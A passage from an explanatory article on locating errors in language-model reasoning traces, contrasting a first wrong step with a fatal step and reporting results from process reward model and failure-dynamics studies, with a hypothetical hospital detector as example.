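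The teacher transferred much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 for every pair of language models and 0.59 to 0.91 on datasets left out of training. Alvarez and Baheri conclude that the geometric signal is stable and that the student fails to capture it. But the teacher receives the correct steps of each test trace, so part of its stability may come from the labels.

### A wrong step and a fatal step are different targets

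GeoReason's success at finding wrong steps on some datasets doesn't contradict the negative result on fatal steps. A step's correctness depends on the step and what came before it, while whether it is fatal depends on what the model would do next.

Suppose the hospital's model adds 128 and 94 and gets 212, then checks the sum and corrects it to 222. The first sum is wrong but not fatal. In another trace, the model might choose a valid method that it can't carry out, and that choice would be fatal if every continuation failed from then on. The wrong step and the fatal step are the same when the model makes a mistake and never returns to it, such as a sign error that spoils the rest of a calculation.

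The difference between a first wrong step and a fatal step is clearest in solutions that contain an error but still reach the right answer, because none of their steps is fatal. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, counted 521 such solutions in ProcessBench.

Zhang and colleagues also labelled 860,000 solutions in two ways, with rollouts and with a language model that judged each step. The two methods agreed on where the error lay in only about 40% of the solutions. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes by the judge. But the labels also train different skills. A model trained on the rollout labels had an average score of 40.1 at finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench, compared with 46.5 for one trained on the judge's labels. A third model, trained on a much smaller set of human labels, scored 56.5.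 (The score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, and 100 is perfect.)

*Beyond the First Error* points out that rollouts can label a wrong step as correct, because reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. Rollouts can also label a correct step as wrong if none of the few continuations reaches the right answer. A rollout that reaches the right answer by an invalid argument still counts as a success.

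The first wrong step may also come much earlier than the fatal one. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro mark the invalid segments in maths traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and people checked its work. More than 85% of the changes from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace, whereas the median fatal step in the Qwen3 traces came 70% to 75% of the way through. Part of this gap may be due to differences between the models and problems.

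Zhu and colleagues then sampled new continuations from the last valid segment before the error. At least one continuation reached the right answer in just over 20% of the failed traces. None did in the rest, so many of those traces may already have been unrecoverable before the first invalid step.

The step the hospital's detector should find depends on how the hospital uses the warning. A person correcting a summary needs to see the first wrong statement, even if the model would have corrected it later. If a system restarts the model instead, it should restart from the last point at which the model could still succeed, which may come before or after the first mistake.
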